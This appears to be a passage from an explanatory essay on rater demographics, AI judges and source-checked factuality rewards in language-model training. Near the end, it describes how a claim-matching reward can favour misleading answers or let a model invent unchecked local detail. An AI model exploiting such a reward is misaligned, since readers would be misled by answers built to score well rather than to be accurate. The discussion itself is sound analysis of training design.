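Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about politeness and offensiveness in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* Because any extra sentence might change a model's ratings, they included placebo profiles as a control, such as telling the model that it lives in house number 5. They found notable effects of gender, race and age in the profiles, whereas earlier studies had found none. Occhipinti and colleagues report that, without a profile, the two commercial models in that study gave ratings furthest from those of Black raters and showed no preference between men and women, which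 fits Occhipinti and colleagues' own results.

Neither study tested a profile such as "a pharmacist in Nairobi". Saakyan and colleagues found that models imitate culturally diverse raters poorly, but their data were about safety and offence too. On factual questions, a further problem is that telling a model it is a Kenyan pharmacist doesn't teach it Kenyan law and may just make it more confident.

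### How an old rater pool lives on

An AI judge can pass an old rater pool's habits on to new models. Suppose a company trains a chat model on the ratings of people in Leeds who can't spot errors about Nairobi pharmacies, then uses that model to judge the answers of its next one. The judge has learned to favour confident answers about Kenyan pharmacies, so it approves them even when they are wrong. Replacing the Leeds raters with people in Nairobi would have little effect if the old judge still did most of the scoring.

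Some of this has happened. Examples include the chat models in Ryan and colleagues' study that learned from GPT-4's preferences, and OpenAI's own caution about the model it used in the public exercise. How much of the raters' judgment survives each step is unknown and may depend on the kind of judgment. A preference for confident wording probably carries over more easily than one rater's view of a particular pharmacy.

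The results from the 23 models offer some evidence that raters don't cause all of a model's leanings. The lean towards White raters was already present in the base models, which no rater had trained, so it came at least partly from the original training text. It was about half as large in the instruction-trained models. Other results show the effect of further training more clearly. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest, and the harm from minority profiles appeared only after that training. But as in the audits of finished models, these changes could come from example answers rather than ratings.

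A company that wants to keep its AI judge could argue that a judge is easier to inspect than a rater pool. The company can have the judge score the same 10,000 answers as panels in Leeds, Manila and Nairobi, find where its scores match only one panel's, and retrain it. Doing that with 40 contractors would be slow and expensive. This is a good argument for checking AI judges, but the checks depend on the company continuing to pay people in all three cities. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise warn against using demographic profiles instead of recruiting raters from the groups concerned.

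### Checking answers against sources

For factual claims, a company can try to leave opinion out of the reward. Software splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against a reference source, and rewards the model for the share of claims that the source supports. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this with Wikipedia in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They trained a small Llama 2 model on pairs of its own answers, marking the better-supported answer in each pair as preferred without using human raters. Its rate of factual errors was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of Meta's chat version of the same model, which had learned from human ratings.

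That is a large improvement, and it addresses the problem of raters who approve whatever sounds right. A confident error about a date of birth gets no reward if it contradicts the encyclopaedia. The approach could also help with places that raters don't know, since a computer can look up a Kenyan regulation as easily as a British one.

This reward does less well with answers that mislead without stating anything false. The softened onion answer could score 100%, because a good reference work could support all three of its claims (about families, sulphur compounds and how long colds last). The blunt answer makes two claims, that the remedy doesn't work and that no good evidence supports it. If the source mentions the lack of evidence but never says that onions don't work, the blunt answer scores 50%. Training would then favour the misleading answer.

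A company can address this by adding another question, such as whether a reader would come away believing that onions cure colds. But it couldn't look up the answer in a reference work. It would have to ask readers or an AI judge, and would again have to decide whose judgment to use.

Choosing the sources also takes judgment, as the lists of permitted websites for contractors showed. Wikipedia is a reasonable source on the life of a famous scientist but a poor one on what a pharmacy in Nairobi can sell. The company also has to decide how to score claims its source doesn't mention. Suppose an answer makes ten claims about a Kenyan pharmacy, and the source supports four, contradicts one and doesn't cover the other five. If unsupported claims count as wrong, the answer scores 40%, and the model may learn to avoid even correct local detail. If the software ignores them, the answer scores 80%,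 and the model can invent local detail without lowering its score. A narrow set of sources can therefore produce either kind of failure, even when no raters are involved.

Sources can also disagree, so someone has to decide whether a health ministry outranks clinical trials. But for most factual questions, ranking sources takes far fewer judgments than rating thousands of answers. The company can publish its list of sources, and a pharmacist in Nairobi can point out that the Kenyan regulator isn't on it. Adding the regulator would correct the reward for every question its rules cover, while hiring the pharmacist as a rater would correct only the answers she rated.
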